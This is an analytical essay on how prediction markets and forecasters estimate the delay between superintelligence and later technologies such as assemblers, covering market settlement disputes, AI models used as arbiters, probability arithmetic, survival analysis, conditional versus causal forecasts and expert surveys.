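Such disputes are rare. Nechepurenko (2026), in *Resolution Is Not Settlement, Part I*, counted 1,604 disputes for 159,447 proposed answers on Polymarket, or about 1%. But they can involve a lot of money. Wen and colleagues found that disputed questions accounted for $972 million in trades.

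The 1% would be a poor guide to disputes about superintelligence, because platforms mostly list questions they can settle. Adegbenro (2026), in *What Prediction Markets Can See*, scored questions about Africa and Latin America from 0 to 4 for how easily a platform could word and settle them. Sports averaged 3.99, elections 3.98, and security and conflict 0.67. Polymarket and Kalshi listed 292 contracts on the Africa Cup of Nations, a football tournament, but only four directly on Sudan's civil war.

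Adegbenro also tested whether ease of settlement predicts which of 131 political events a platform will list. The effect went in the expected direction but did not meet the standard Adegbenro had set in advance, so the evidence for this explanation is only suggestive. A question about superintelligence would probably score low on ease of settlement, because it has no official result and no repeated versions for platforms to learn from.

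Rules can also change while people are trading. Nechepurenko found 1,549 clarifications by question creators. When matched to the requests for an answer that they affected, 83% came after the request but before anyone had proposed an answer. The creator of an assembler question that stays open for decades might have to clarify "superintelligence" several times, and each clarification could change the trigger.

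Even these detailed records don't measure the recognition lag. The blockchain has exact times for proposals and disputes but not for the events themselves, and Nechepurenko had no general record of when the evidence became public. On Polymarket's newer systems, the median time from a request to the first proposed answer is between two and nine days, depending on the system, but a request can come before the event.

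### AI systems as arbiters

An AI system could settle questions faster and more cheaply than a panel or a vote. Wen and colleagues tested five models on 259 disputed Polymarket questions that UMA had already settled. They told each model to limit its web searches to information from before UMA's decision, ran it three times and took the majority answer. DeepSeek V3.1 agreed with UMA in 89.58% of cases, Qwen Max in 89.19% and Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 88.03%.

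This measures agreement with token holders, who can be wrong. If they misread a question, a model that misread it the same way would get a better score. A model may also use later information even when told to ignore it, and articles about UMA's decision would have given away the answer.

The models were much worse at predicting which questions would be disputed. Given only the rules and dates of 1,098 questions, half of them disputed, the best model was right 57% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Wen and colleagues conclude that most disputes come from changing facts and incomplete or conflicting reports rather than from the wording. If so, careful wording would prevent fewer disputes over a superintelligence question than one might hope.

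Kota tested groups of three models on 1,189 Kalshi questions, giving them all the same evidence. The best single model was right 82.42% of the time. A vote weighted by confidence raised accuracy only to 83.43%, because the models tended to make the same mistakes. Letting the models debate lowered accuracy to about 76%, because models that were confidently wrong persuaded others to give up correct answers.

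The models were far more accurate when they agreed. On the 47% of questions where all three gave the same answer with high confidence, they were right 97.87% of the time. Kota proposes settling those questions automatically and leaving the rest to people. The models in both experiments are well behind the best ones of late 2026, so newer models would probably be more accurate.

Making models better at checking facts wouldn't settle which criteria for superintelligence an AI arbiter should apply if experts use different ones. The arbiter might also have to rule on its own abilities or those of a competitor's model, and its developer could gain from the decision. Under Kota's proposal, a question like this should go to people whenever the models disagree, so a panel or a vote would again decide it.

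### Equivalent questions with different prices

Two markets on the same question can have different prices even when they settle it in the same way. Gebele and Matthes compared more than 100,000 events on ten platforms between 2018 and 2025, and found that about 6% were on more than one platform at the same time. Prices for equivalent questions differed by 2–4% on average after allowing for trading costs, even in heavily traded markets.

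Traders could in principle close these gaps at a profit by buying "yes" on the platform where it is cheaper and "no" on the other. But they can't cancel one position against the other, so they have to leave money on both platforms until the markets settle. Gebele and Matthes attribute the gaps to such obstacles rather than to disagreement about the events. A difference of a few points between two superintelligence markets is therefore weak evidence that their traders hold different views.

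The trade is also safe only if both platforms settle the question the same way. Suppose both ask whether an assembler will arrive within a year of superintelligence. In the earlier example, a platform that dates both events by their public recognition would record a delay of zero and answer "yes", while one that uses historians' date for superintelligence and the validation date for the assembler would record 18 months and answer "no". A trader who had bought "no" on the first platform and "yes" on the second would lose both bets.

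## The arithmetic of the time between two uncertain dates

Even if every judge would settle on the same two dates, a forecaster today knows neither. If *S* is the date of the trigger, superintelligence, and *T* is the date of the target technology, the delay is *D* = *T* − *S*. A forecaster who has a probability for every possible *S*, and separately for every possible *T*, still can't work out the probabilities for *D* without the joint distribution, which gives the probability of each pair of dates.

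### Why two separate forecasts aren't enough

Suppose that superintelligence is equally likely to arrive in 2030 or 2050. If it arrives in 2030, the target technology follows ten years later, in 2040. If it arrives in 2050, the technology follows only two years later, in 2052. The technology is therefore equally likely to arrive in 2040 or 2052.

A forecaster might know only that superintelligence is equally likely to arrive in 2030 or 2050, and that the delay is equally likely to be two or ten years. If they treat date and delay as independent, they will give a 25% chance to each of 2032, 2040, 2052 and 2060. This puts half of their probability on 2032 and 2060, when the target can't arrive.

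The same thing goes wrong in the other direction. Someone who starts from the two calendar forecasts, 2030 or 2050 for superintelligence and 2040 or 2052 for the target, can combine them in several ways:

| How the dates go together | Possible delays (equally likely) | Chance that the target comes first |
|---|---|---|
| Early with early, late with late | 10 or 2 years | 0% |
| Independently | 22, 10, 2 or −10 years | 25% |
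| Early with late, late with early | 22 or −10 years | 50% |

The average delay is six years in every row, because the average of a difference is always the difference of the averages, but the rest of the delay's distribution changes from row to row. Two perfectly calibrated markets, one on the date of superintelligence and one on the date of assemblers, would therefore determine the average delay but not the chance that it is under a year.

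A copula is a function that combines separate distributions into a joint one. *Dependence modeling for recurrent event times subject to right-censoring with D-vine copulas* (Barthel, Geerdens and colleagues, 2017) uses copulas to study the times between asthma attacks in 232 children. With data on that many children, researchers can estimate how one interval is related to the next, but a forecaster of superintelligence has to rely on argument to relate the two dates.

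There are arguments on both sides, even about the speed of AI progress itself. According to Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage*, if AI research becomes fully automated only by 2045, AI will probably improve more slowly afterwards than if automation had come sooner. Late dates would then go with long delays. *Short timelines and slow, continuous takeoff as the safest path to AGI* argues the opposite, that slow progress after AGI is more likely if AGI comes soon. One reason is that unused computing power would build up during a moratorium on large training runs, and developers could later use it all at once.

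Ordinary research also affects the wait for an assembler. Chemists will keep working before superintelligence arrives, so a later superintelligence would have less left to do. Suppose that, once superintelligence exists, the chance of completing an assembler is 5% a year until 2050 and 30% a year after that. The median wait would be between 13 and 14 years for a superintelligence created in 2030, but only about two years for one created in 2050.

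The hazard is the chance that an event happens in the next short period, given that it hasn't happened yet. *Simulating recurrent event data with hazard functions* derives the general rule that if the hazard changes with calendar time, the wait after one event depends on the date of that event. A forecaster who gives the same delay no matter when superintelligence arrives is therefore assuming that the work gets no easier before then.

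### Medians don't add

Forecasting platforms usually publish medians, which can't be added the way averages can. Suppose weak AGI is equally likely to be 1, 2 or 9 years away, and superintelligence is equally likely to take another 1, 2 or 9 years. Both medians are 2 years, so adding them gives 4. But if the two periods are independent, the nine equally likely totals are 2, 3, 3, 4, 10, 10, 11, 11 and 18 years, and the median total is 10.

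If a long wait for weak AGI always came with a long wait for superintelligence, the totals would be 2, 4 and 18 years, and the median would be 4. Adding the medians gives the right answer here because the two periods rise and fall together perfectly. Otherwise, the result can be far off when the distributions are lopsided.

The distributions on Metaculus are very lopsided. These were the forecasts in mid-2026:

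| Question | Median | Middle half of the forecast | Forecasters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Date of weak AGI | 3 September 2027 | September 2026 to November 2029 | about 1,800 |
| Delay from weak AGI to superintelligence | 28.1 months | 8.45 to 117 months | 357 |
| Date of general AI | 8 November 2030 | March 2028 to October 2036 | about 1,900 |

Adding the median delay to the median date for weak AGI puts superintelligence in January 2030, ten months before the median for general AI, but the published figures allow almost any order. Weak AGI arriving by 23 September 2026 and a delay of 8.45 months or less each have a 25% chance. Superintelligence can arrive by early June 2027 only if at least one of these happens, so its chance of arriving by then is at most 50%. Similar reasoning with the 75th percentiles gives at least a 50% chance of superintelligence by August 2039. The median for superintelligence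 could therefore be anywhere from June 2027 to August 2039, depending on how the delay varies with the date of weak AGI.

If the arrival date of general AI and the delay from then to superintelligence are independent, the median date for superintelligence is probably much later than January 2030, because the delay forecast is skewed towards longer delays. Its middle half runs from about 20 months below the median to 89 months above it. Fitting log-normal curves, which have a long right tail, to the published ranges gives a median for superintelligence of around 2032. The exact year depends on the tails, but this estimate puts superintelligence after general AI instead of before it.

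People noticed the mismatch years ago. *Are Metaculus AI Timelines Inconsistent?*, a forum post written when the median forecast for weak AGI was April 2026, subtracts that date from the median for general AI and gets about 57 months. But the median on the direct question about the delay to superintelligence was 25.82 months. In October 2025, adding the delay to the median on Anthony's weak AGI question still gave a date almost three years before the median for general AI.

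Some replies to the post pointed out that the difference between two medians need not equal the median difference, so even a group of consistent forecasters could produce these numbers. Others suggested that different people answer each question, that some forget to update old forecasts, and that too few have a reason to correct the discrepancy. The forecaster counts confirm that the groups differ, since at least 1,400 of the people who forecast the date of weak AGI didn't forecast the delay.

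The definitions also differ. *Forecasting AGI* points out that the robotics test could delay general AI until after an AI can do every purely intellectual task.

Showing that forecasters contradict themselves requires two events where the first can't happen without the second, as with consequential and complex APM. If every superintelligence would also pass the general AI tests, anyone who gave superintelligence a 40% chance and general AI a 30% chance of arriving by 2030 would be incoherent, whatever the shape of their distributions. Comparing a sum of medians with a third median can't show a contradiction.

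### When superintelligence has to come first

Questions about the delay after superintelligence usually leave out the cases where the technology arrives first. In the toy case with independent dates, the delays are 22, 10, 2 and −10 years. Excluding the negative delay raises the average from six years to more than eleven. It also changes the expected dates of both superintelligence and the technology.

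Assuming that superintelligence comes first also changes the forecast for when it arrives. Superintelligence arrives in 2030 in two of the three remaining cases, so the chance of that date rises from 50% to 67%. Learning that superintelligence came first is evidence that it came early. A forecaster who estimates the delay under this condition and then adds it to their unconditional forecast for superintelligence is combining estimates that cover different sets of futures.

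On Manifold's assembler market, the correction is tiny at current prices. "Other" is priced at only 1.5%, so removing it raises "181–365 days" from 51% to about 52%. The correction would matter more with a stricter definition of superintelligence.

### What survival analysis adds

Medical statisticians have studied delays of this kind with real data, and call the time between successive events a gap time. *Nonparametric estimation of the gap time distributions for serial events* (Lin et al., 1999) allows for events "of entirely different natures", as superintelligence and an assembler would be.

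The main difficulty is that a study can end before the period it is measuring does. Wang and Wells (1998), in *Nonparametric estimation of successive duration times under dependent censoring*, give the example of HIV, where an incubation period comes before clinical AIDS. If a patient develops AIDS shortly before the study ends, researchers may learn only that the second period lasted at least a few months. Statisticians call such an observation right-censored.

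The Kaplan–Meier estimator, the usual tool for censored data, estimates the share of cases still waiting after each length of time. It works if the two periods are unrelated. But if patients with a long first period also tend to have a long second one, the study will most often cut off the longest second periods, and the estimator will underestimate the length of the second period.

Wang and Wells measured the error in 1,000 simulations of 250 cases each. When the two periods were fairly strongly linked, the true share of second periods longer than a certain length was 31.3%, but the Kaplan–Meier estimates averaged about 20.6%. Wang and Wells's own method averaged 30.6%. It gives more weight to cases that the study was less likely to still be observing. A case with a 50% chance of remaining under observation counts twice, to make up for a similar case that the study lost.

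The assembler question has the same structure, because Manifold's market appears to close in 2070. The market can record a delay of up to 40 years if superintelligence comes in 2030, but only up to ten years if it comes in 2060. Forecasters who look to history for typical delays already face this problem. An invention from 1950 has had 76 years to lead to a later one, while an invention from 2020 has had six. Averaging only the pairs in which the later invention has already arrived therefore gives short delays too much weight.

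Wang and Wells' weights can't produce a forecast for superintelligence because they require many observed cases, and the first superintelligence will be created only once. Some methods reviewed in *Nonparametric Marginal Analysis of Recurrent Events Data under Competing Risks* (2017) assume that every gap in a series follows the same distribution. That may be reasonable for repeated asthma attacks, but the time it takes to build a superintelligence is little help in predicting how long an assembler would take afterwards.

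### Allowing for "never"

An assembler might never arrive, because physics rules it out or because nobody wants to build one. The simplest way to include this is to split the forecast in two:

*F*(*d*) = π × *G*(*d*)

Here *F*(*d*) is the chance that the target arrives within a delay *d*, π is the chance that it ever arrives, and *G*(*d*) is the chance that it arrives within *d* if it arrives at all. Suppose π is 60% and the median delay, if the target arrives at all, is two years. The chance that it arrives within two years is then 0.6 × 0.5, or 30%.

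"The median delay is two years" is therefore ambiguous. For the overall chance of arrival to reach 50%, *G* has to reach 83%. If the hazard is constant for targets that do arrive, that takes a little over five years. If π were below 50%, the overall median would be "never", however quickly the technology came in the futures where it did arrive.

A single fixed-window question can't separate the two parts. Consider a second forecaster who is sure that the target will arrive but expects it to take longer, with a median of 3.9 years. Both forecasters give 30% for two years, and only longer windows reveal the disagreement:

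| Time after superintelligence | 60% chance of ever arriving, median 2 years if so | Certain to arrive, median 3.9 years |
|---|---|---|
| 2 years | 30% | 30% |
| 5 years | 49% | 59% |
| 10 years | 58% | 83% |
| 30 years | 60% | 99.5% |

If the technology hasn't arrived after four years, the forecaster who started with a 60% chance that it would ever arrive should lower that to 27%, while the other would still be certain it will.

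Duration questions often combine "never" with "very late". A 2025 copy of Metaculus's question on the delay from weak AGI to superintelligence shows an overall median of 29.9 months, with 12.1% of the probability on more than 600 months, the top of the scale. If all of that 12.1% stands for "never", the median for the futures in which superintelligence arrives falls to about 22 months, but if it stands for delays of sixty or a hundred years, the median stays at 29.9 months.

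### Whether and when in Polymarket prices

*Whether Is Not When* (Fan, Sun and Zhao, 2026) measures how much forecasters of wars and diplomacy know about each part, using 1.24 billion trades on Polymarket up to September 2026. It relies on deadline ladders, which are sets of contracts on the same event with successive deadlines.

AI also has prediction markets with successive deadlines. *Forecasting AGI* reports that in early 2025, Manifold traders gave AGI a 14% chance of arriving before 2026 and a 57% chance of arriving before 2029. Subtracting the first from the second gives a 43% chance that it arrives from 2026 through 2028.

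Fan and colleagues' main example is the US strike on Iran on 28 February 2026. A week earlier, a contract for a strike by 28 February cost 0.20, one for 31 March 0.63 and one for 31 December 0.75. The last price is π, a 75% chance of a strike by the end of the year. Dividing 0.20 by 0.75 gives *G*, a 27% chance that a strike would come by 28 February if it came by 31 December. Traders mostly expected a strike after 28 February, but the February contract alone would have suggested that they thought a strike was unlikely.

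A contract with a later deadline should never cost less than one with an earlier deadline, since it pays out whenever the earlier one does. Fan and colleagues smooth out any violations of this rule, which exceeded two percentage points on only 0.6% of the days they examined.

They then grade each day's forecast with the log score, which is the logarithm of the probability given to what happened. Because the log of a product is the sum of the logs, the score splits exactly into a part for whether the event happens and a part for when. If we use only the three Iran prices above, the forecast gave a probability of 0.75 × 0.27 = 0.20 to what happened. In base 2, the score is −0.4 for whether plus −1.9 for when, or −2.3 in total, so most of the penalty comes from the date. If no strike had happened by December, the whole score would have been for whether, since there would have been no date to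 grade.

Fan and colleagues measure the information in each part of the market's forecast by comparing it with a forecast that lacks that information. They compare the "whether" part with how often similar events happened. They compare the "when" part with a forecast that has the same π as the market but gives the event the same chance on every day until the last deadline. They express the improvement in bits, where one bit means giving twice the probability to what happened.

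They grouped 1,551 contracts into 338 ladders, of which 282 had enough recent prices to score, on a total of 12,573 days. Prices contained 0.25 bits a day about whether the event would happen and 0.04 bits about when, so timing made up 13% of the information. Almost all of the timing information came from days when traders already gave the event at least a 50% chance. When the chance was below 20%, prices did worse on timing than the constant daily probability.

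The one eighth needs some care because two thirds of the scored days belong to ladders whose event never happened, and these days add nothing to the timing part by construction. On the other days, prices still contained only 0.11 bits about timing. The estimate is also imprecise because the ladders cover only 45 separate conflicts or storylines. The 95% interval for the timing improvement includes zero, so traders may have known nothing about dates beyond the constant daily probability.

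### How early prices moved

Fan and colleagues also dated 208 unscheduled geopolitical events, such as strikes, ceasefires and talks. An AI agent searched the web at least twice for the earliest report of each, and they dropped events whose dates still disagreed by more than six hours. They then checked whether the most heavily traded contract on each event had cost at least 0.5 beforehand.

One day before the first report, this was true for 109 of the 193 events with a contract trading, or 56%. It was true for 43% a week before and 78% one minute before. By contrast, prices pointed to the right result a day ahead for all 51 central-bank decisions in the study, whose dates everyone knew.

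A recall of 56% measures how many of the events that happened traders could foresee. The prices on the events they missed could still have been right. If 30% of events priced at 0.3 happen, those prices are perfectly calibrated, even though each event that happens counts as a miss.

Contract prices predicted some kinds of event much better than others. The median price a day before the event was 0.97 for talks, meetings and calls, but 0.32 for military strikes and for ceasefires. The median also varied with the deadline, from 0.10 for contracts that expired within a day after the event to 0.78 for those with at least 90 days left.

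Fan and colleagues also estimated a date for each of 50 events from its ladder, using the first deadline priced at 0.5 or more. One day before the event, eight ladders had no such deadline. For the other 42, the estimate was too late by a median of 18 days. Wide gaps between deadlines explain only part of this error, since in a similar group of 72 events the nearest deadline was typically about two days after the event.

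A few traders did make money by betting on dates. The 1% of accounts with the largest timing profits made 80% of all such profits, and some accounts kept winning in later ladders, which suggests skill. But adding their trades to current prices didn't improve predictions of whether an event would happen within three days.

Warnings of an event are somewhat more accurate when they use the whole ladder of prices instead of a single contract. Fan and colleagues compared the two for warnings of an event within seven days, using the contract with the first deadline after that week as the single contract. When each method caught half the events, 26.5% of the warnings from the full ladder were right, compared with 21.1% from the single contract.

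### From weeks to decades

These percentages don't carry over directly to superintelligence, because Fan and colleagues studied one platform and one kind of event, mostly over days and months. Governments hide preparations for a strike, while scientists often publish partial results for years before a machine works. An assembler developed in the open might be as visible in advance as diplomatic talks were, but one developed secretly inside an AI company would be harder to see coming, as a strike is.

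Still, Polymarket traders had money at stake, results within months and many similar events to learn from, all of which forecasters of superintelligence lack. Even so, the traders knew much more about whether an event would happen than about when. This is a reason to doubt precise estimates of a delay that rest only on a crowd's judgment. It is weaker evidence against an estimate worked out from the engineering, because traders had no comparable analysis for most events on Polymarket.

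Fan and colleagues' comparison also shows how much knowledge of timing a forecast implies. Manifold's prices give a 68.5% chance of an assembler within two years of superintelligence. A constant daily probability with the same two-year total would put about 19% between days 181 and 365, but Manifold's prices put 51% there. If the prices are right, they should beat the constant probability by an average of about 0.67 bits when an assembler arrives within two years. That is six times the 0.11 bits that Polymarket prices contained about events that happened, and the Manifold market has about ten traders.

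## How forecasters reason when told to suppose that superintelligence exists

To estimate how long after superintelligence a technology would arrive, a forecaster has to imagine a world that contains a superintelligence. Some people add one to today's world and leave everything else as it is. Others ask which futures lead to a superintelligence and imagine those. Only the second method gives a conditional probability, and the two can produce very different estimates of the delay.

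If superintelligence arrives in 2028, AI companies must have built it with something close to today's methods and data centres, no war or treaty stopped them, and chemistry laboratories look much as they do now. If it arrives in 2060, something probably delayed it, such as a technical barrier, an international ban or a war that destroyed chip factories. Chemists will also have had another 32 years to work, and governments may have had time to make rules about what an AI can build.

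In both futures, the world would have changed before superintelligence arrived. Even by 2028, slightly weaker AI systems would have worked on chemistry for a while, and companies might have built automated laboratories for them. A forecaster who imagines a superintelligence starting from today's laboratories will probably overestimate the delay.

### Finding out and bringing about

Learning that superintelligence exists also gives a forecaster information about the rest of the world that making it exist would not. Statisticians write the probability of *A* given that *B* happens as P(*A* | *B*), and the probability of *A* if somebody brings *B* about as P(*A* | do(*B*)).

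An invented example shows how far apart they can be. Suppose that scientific research is equally likely to be easy or hard to automate, and that superintelligence arrives eventually in either case. If research is easy to automate, superintelligence has an 80% chance of arriving by 2030, and an assembler then has a 60% chance of following within two years. If it is hard, those chances are 20% and 10%.

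| What the forecaster supposes | Chance that research is easy to automate | Chance of an assembler within two years |
|---|---|---|
| Superintelligence arrived by 2030 | 80% | 50% |
| Superintelligence arrived after 2030 | 20% | 20% |
| Somebody made it arrive by 2030 in either case | 50% | 35% |

An early arrival is evidence that research is easy to automate, which is also good news for the assembler. If a government forced an early arrival with a huge subsidy, the date would no longer be evidence of anything, and the chance would drop from 50% to 35%. The last row uses a rule called the back-door adjustment:

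P(*A* | do(*B*)) = Σ P(*z*) × P(*A* | *B*, *z*)

Here *z* is the hidden factor, in this case how easy research is to automate. An ordinary conditional probability uses P(*z* | *B*) in place of P(*z*). The rule works only if *z* covers everything that influences both events, and nobody could list all those influences for superintelligence.

Someone trading on Manifold's assembler question should use the ordinary conditional probability, because the answer depends on what happens in the world where superintelligence actually arrives. A government deciding whether to subsidize faster AI development to get a technology sooner needs the causal probability. If it relied on the trader's 50%, it would overestimate how much the subsidy would help.

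### The dispute over conditional markets

Forecasters have argued about this distinction mainly when discussing futarchy, the economist Robin Hanson's proposal to choose policies with conditional prediction markets. Traders would bet on an outcome under each policy, and the government would adopt the policy with the best price. A 2015 post, *Prediction Markets are Confounded*, objected that such prices estimate non-causal probabilities. The blogger Dynomight made the same objection in 2022, in *Prediction market does not imply causation*, and more forcefully in 2025.

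The later post, Dynomight's *Futarchy's fundamental flaw*, gives the example of a market on the chance of nuclear war if President Trump imposes a no-fly zone over Ukraine. Traders would consider the danger of fighting between American and Russian forces, and also that a president who had just imposed a no-fly zone might be inclined to take other risks. The price would reflect both, even though only the first is an effect of the no-fly zone.

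Letting the market make the decision doesn't solve the problem. Dynomight imagines two coins. Coin A lands heads 60% of the time, while coin B has a 59% chance of always landing heads and a 41% chance of always landing tails. People bet on heads for each coin, and the organiser flips whichever coin has the higher price and cancels the bets on the other. If traders might learn which way coin B lands before the flip, a bet on it is attractive, because they will bid it up if it always lands heads and get their money back if it doesn't. Coin B can therefore have the higher price even though everyone thinks coin A is more likely to land heads.

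*Manifold becomes a battleground for a long-standing debate* reports that a Manifold user ran this market and traders bid coin B up to about 90%. The article defends futarchy by arguing that the set-up is artificial, since traders know the exact odds and the truth about one option comes out just before the decision.

In *Futarchy's Minor Flaw*, Hanson agrees that the prices in the coin example are badly biased. He blames the order of events, in which traders set a price, new information appears, and then somebody decides. His remedies are to let people with inside information trade and to announce the moment of decision shortly beforehand. In an earlier post, *Decision Selection Bias*, he also suggests rejecting 5% of winning proposals at random, so that some decisions carry no hidden information. A reader replied that this would help only if the bets were conditional on the random decisions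 themselves.

Hanson's remedies could work for a company considering replacing its chief executive. They are of little use for superintelligence, because nobody will decide by lottery whether to create the first one, and traders setting prices today will learn a great deal before it arrives. Changing how the bets pay wouldn't help either, because the causal effect depends on the futures in which a bet is called off as well as those in which it stands. Dynomight proves that two traders who agree about every future in which a bet stands will pay the same for it, however much they disagree about the others.

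This is a serious objection to using a delay forecast to decide whether to build superintelligence, but it doesn't undermine the forecast as a prediction, which only has to be right about the futures in which superintelligence arrives.

### One condition, two groups of forecasters

If people disagree about the future only because they expect different progress in AI, asking them all to suppose the same progress should make them agree. In 2025 METR, an organisation that tests what AI systems can do, worked with the Forecasting Research Institute to try this in a pilot with eight experts in forecasting AI and ten superforecasters.

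The main question was whether AI progress would become three times as fast before 2029. METR measured progress in "effective compute", which combines growth in computing power with improvements in algorithms. Progress counted as three times as fast if effective compute grew as much within two years as it did in the six years from 2018 to 2024.

| What forecasters supposed | Experts (median) | Superforecasters (median) |
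|---|---|---|
| Nothing in particular | 20% | 8% |
| AI beats human researchers at open-ended, month-long projects | 20.5% | 18% |

The condition reduced the gap from 12 percentage points to 2.5, and nearly all of the movement came from the superforecasters. The experts either already expected AI to succeed at such projects or thought that success would be weak evidence about acceleration. The superforecasters can't have been very confident that AI would succeed. If acceleration has an 8% chance overall and an 18% chance when the condition holds, the chance of the condition is at most 8/18, or 44%. This limit is only rough, because a group's medians needn't follow the probability rules that each member's forecasts should.

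Supposing that AI had passed a test of shorter tasks made little difference to the forecasts, since many forecasters already expected it to pass by 2027. A condition that people think is almost certain can't change their forecasts much.

Experts and superforecasters remained far apart on what acceleration would do to society. Both groups considered four extreme events, including a doubling or halving of the world's energy consumption in a single year. The experts' median forecast was above 18% for every event, and the superforecasters' was below 0.5%. Both groups raised their forecasts by similar proportions when they supposed a threefold or even a tenfold acceleration, so the experts' forecasts stayed many times higher. For example, if forecasts of 0.4% and 18% both tripled, they would become 1.2% and 54%.

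Part of the disagreement came from different interpretations of the condition. The experts generally took a threefold acceleration to mean that AGI had arrived, while the superforecasters were split. The superforecasters also doubted that AGI would have such effects, because they expected technical and physical barriers and human intervention. A question about an assembler is more like the questions about society than the one about acceleration, because it concerns what advanced AI would lead to. So it may divide forecasters just as much, even if they agree on when superintelligence will arrive.

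METR describes these results as suggestive. With eight people in one group and ten in the other, one or two changed answers could move a median noticeably.

### Economic growth with and without rapid AI progress

*Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026), a working paper from the Federal Reserve Bank of Chicago, found a similar pattern in a much larger survey. The final sample included 69 economists, 52 AI experts from industry and policy, 38 superforecasters and 401 members of the public. They forecast the US economy twice, first without any assumption about AI and then supposing "rapid" progress by 2030, a scenario in which AI surpasses people at most cognitive and physical tasks.

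These are the median forecasts for annual growth in GDP, the total output of the economy:

| Group | 2025–2029, no assumption | 2025–2029, rapid AI | 2045–2049, no assumption | 2045–2049, rapid AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Economists | 2.5% | 3.3% | 2.5% | 3.5% |
| AI experts | 2.5% | 3.7% | 3.0% | 5.3% |
| Superforecasters | 2.5% | 3.7% | 2.5% | 4.0% |
| General public | 2.4% | 3.5% | 2.8% | 4.5% |

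Even if AI outperforms people at most tasks by 2030, the median economist expects growth two decades later to be only one percentage point higher. Economists' reasons include slow adoption, shortages of energy and chips, and an ageing population. These forecasts are hard to reconcile with factories that build almost anything from atoms by the 2040s, but they don't rule out a laboratory assembler, which could satisfy Manifold's question without affecting GDP. Karger and colleagues suggest participants may have relied too much on the historical data that the survey displayed prominently.

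Economists expect 55.0% of adults to be in the labour force in 2050 if AI progress is rapid and 59.2% if it is slow, compared with 62% today. Karger and colleagues attribute the 4.2-point gap, or around 10 million workers, to AI, but they caution in a footnote that worlds with rapid and slow progress probably differ in other ways too. For example, a country with rapid progress might also have looser regulation, which would affect employment by itself.

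Forecasters disagreed more about the effects of AI than about its progress. In forecasts of growth for 2025–2029, economists' disagreement over which scenario would come true accounted for 0.3% of the total variance, while their disagreement over growth within a scenario accounted for 16.1%. Most of the rest was each economist's own uncertainty. When they supposed rapid AI progress, the overall standard deviation of growth rose from 1.5 to 2.0 percentage points.

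Some of the disagreement about effects could come from economists imagining different scenarios. One might imagine AI that only just qualifies as rapid progress, while another imagines AI far beyond that. The most common departures from the written scenario were assuming faster progress in cognitive work and slower progress in robotics. The instruction to "suppose that superintelligence exists" is just as open to interpretation.

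### Catastrophe and cybercrime in LEAP's ninth survey

The Forecasting Research Institute's expert panel, LEAP, used similar scenarios in its ninth survey, in May and June 2026. The results are in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026). The panel estimated the chance of an AI-related catastrophe that kills more than 10% of humanity within five years. The experts' median forecasts were:

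| Deadline | Slow AI progress by 2030 | Rapid AI progress by 2030 |
|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 0.08% | 1% |
| 2050 | 1% | 5% |
| 2100 | 2% | 10% |

Assuming rapid progress, the median expert gave a 15% chance of a catastrophe on that scale from any cause by 2100. The typical expert attributed about two thirds of the total risk to AI in the rapid scenario and about 30% in the slow one. The experts also gave a 25% chance that, after rapid progress, at least two of the eight largest democracies would become authoritarian by 2040.

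The institute suggests that these comparisons partly identify the additional risk from rapid progress. Some of the forecasters' reasons are causal, in particular that faster progress leaves society less time to adapt. But the survey's cybercrime figures show that a condition can also work as evidence. The median expert expected people to report losses of $46 billion to the FBI in 2031 if progress is slow and $70 billion if it is rapid. The forecasts already differed for 2026, at $25 billion and $31 billion respectively.

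The state of AI in 2030 can't affect losses in 2026. Faster AI progress in the second half of 2026 might cause some of the $6 billion difference, but the year was almost half over when the experts answered. They may also have reasoned that if AI turns out to be very capable by 2030, it is probably already more useful to criminals than it seems. That is a sensible way to answer a conditional question, but it also means slowing AI after 2026 wouldn't save the full $6 billion.

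### Checking the parts against the whole

Conditional forecasts have to fit together with unconditional ones. If *A* is the target and *B* is the condition, the law of total probability requires:

P(*A*) = P(*B*) × P(*A* | *B*) + P(not *B*) × P(*A* | not *B*)

Take Manifold's 41% price for complex APM before 2040, and the upper end of Ben Snodin's estimate that advanced nanotechnology has a 1–2% chance by then without transformative AI. If transformative AI has an 80% chance of arriving by 2040, then:

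0.41 = 0.8 × P(*A* | *B*) + 0.2 × 0.02

The chance of APM with transformative AI is therefore 0.406 / 0.8, or about 51%. A trader who accepts the other three numbers but thinks that APM would almost certainly follow transformative AI by 2040 is contradicting themselves. The result depends heavily on the chance of transformative AI:

| Chance of transformative AI by 2040 | Implied chance of APM by 2040 with it |
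|---|---|
| 95% | 43% |
| 80% | 51% |
| 60% | 67% |
| 40% | 99.5% |

If the chance of transformative AI were below about 39.8%, no probability could make the numbers fit, so at least one of the other two numbers would have to change, though the check doesn't show which. Snodin's definition of the technology is also stricter than Manifold's definition of complex APM, so the 2% may be too low for this purpose.

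The 51% is an average over all the years in which transformative AI could arrive. Suppose that an arrival before 2033 and an arrival from 2033 to 2040 are equally likely. If APM has a 70% chance of following by 2040 in the early case, its chance in the late case must be about 32%. Anyone who quotes a single conditional probability can use this check to make explicit how much the date matters. The difference between 51% and 2% doesn't measure the causal effect of transformative AI, because a war or a long depression may also have occurred in the futures without it.

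The Chicago Fed survey passes a similar check for the group as a whole. On average, the economists gave slow, moderate and rapid progress probabilities of 38.6%, 47.4% and 14.0%. Their median growth forecasts for 2025–2029 under those scenarios were 2.0%, 2.6% and 3.3%. Weighting these forecasts by the probabilities gives 2.47%, almost exactly the 2.5% they forecast without assuming any scenario.

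Individual economists did less well. Between 11% and 21% of their forecasts, depending on the question, implied an impossible distribution for the remaining scenarios. Suppose someone gives rapid progress a 30% chance, and expects growth of 4.5% if it happens and 2.5% overall. The difference between the scenarios alone requires an overall standard deviation of at least 1.3 points. If their stated range implies only 1 point, their answers can't all be right. Karger and colleagues note that the curves they fitted to people's answers may have caused some of these failures.

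### Consistency checks for language models

We can't score forecasts about the world after superintelligence until it exists, but we can already check whether related forecasts contradict each other. *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues, 2024) introduces a measure of such contradictions in AI systems' forecasts, based on the profit a trader could guarantee by betting against them. If a model gives both main US parties a 60% chance of winning the same election, the trader can sell a contract on each for 60 cents that pays $1 if that party wins. The trader collects $1.20 and pays out at most $1, making at least 20 cents whoever wins.

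Questions about delays offer many such checks. For example, the probabilities of Manifold's nine answers should add up to 100%.

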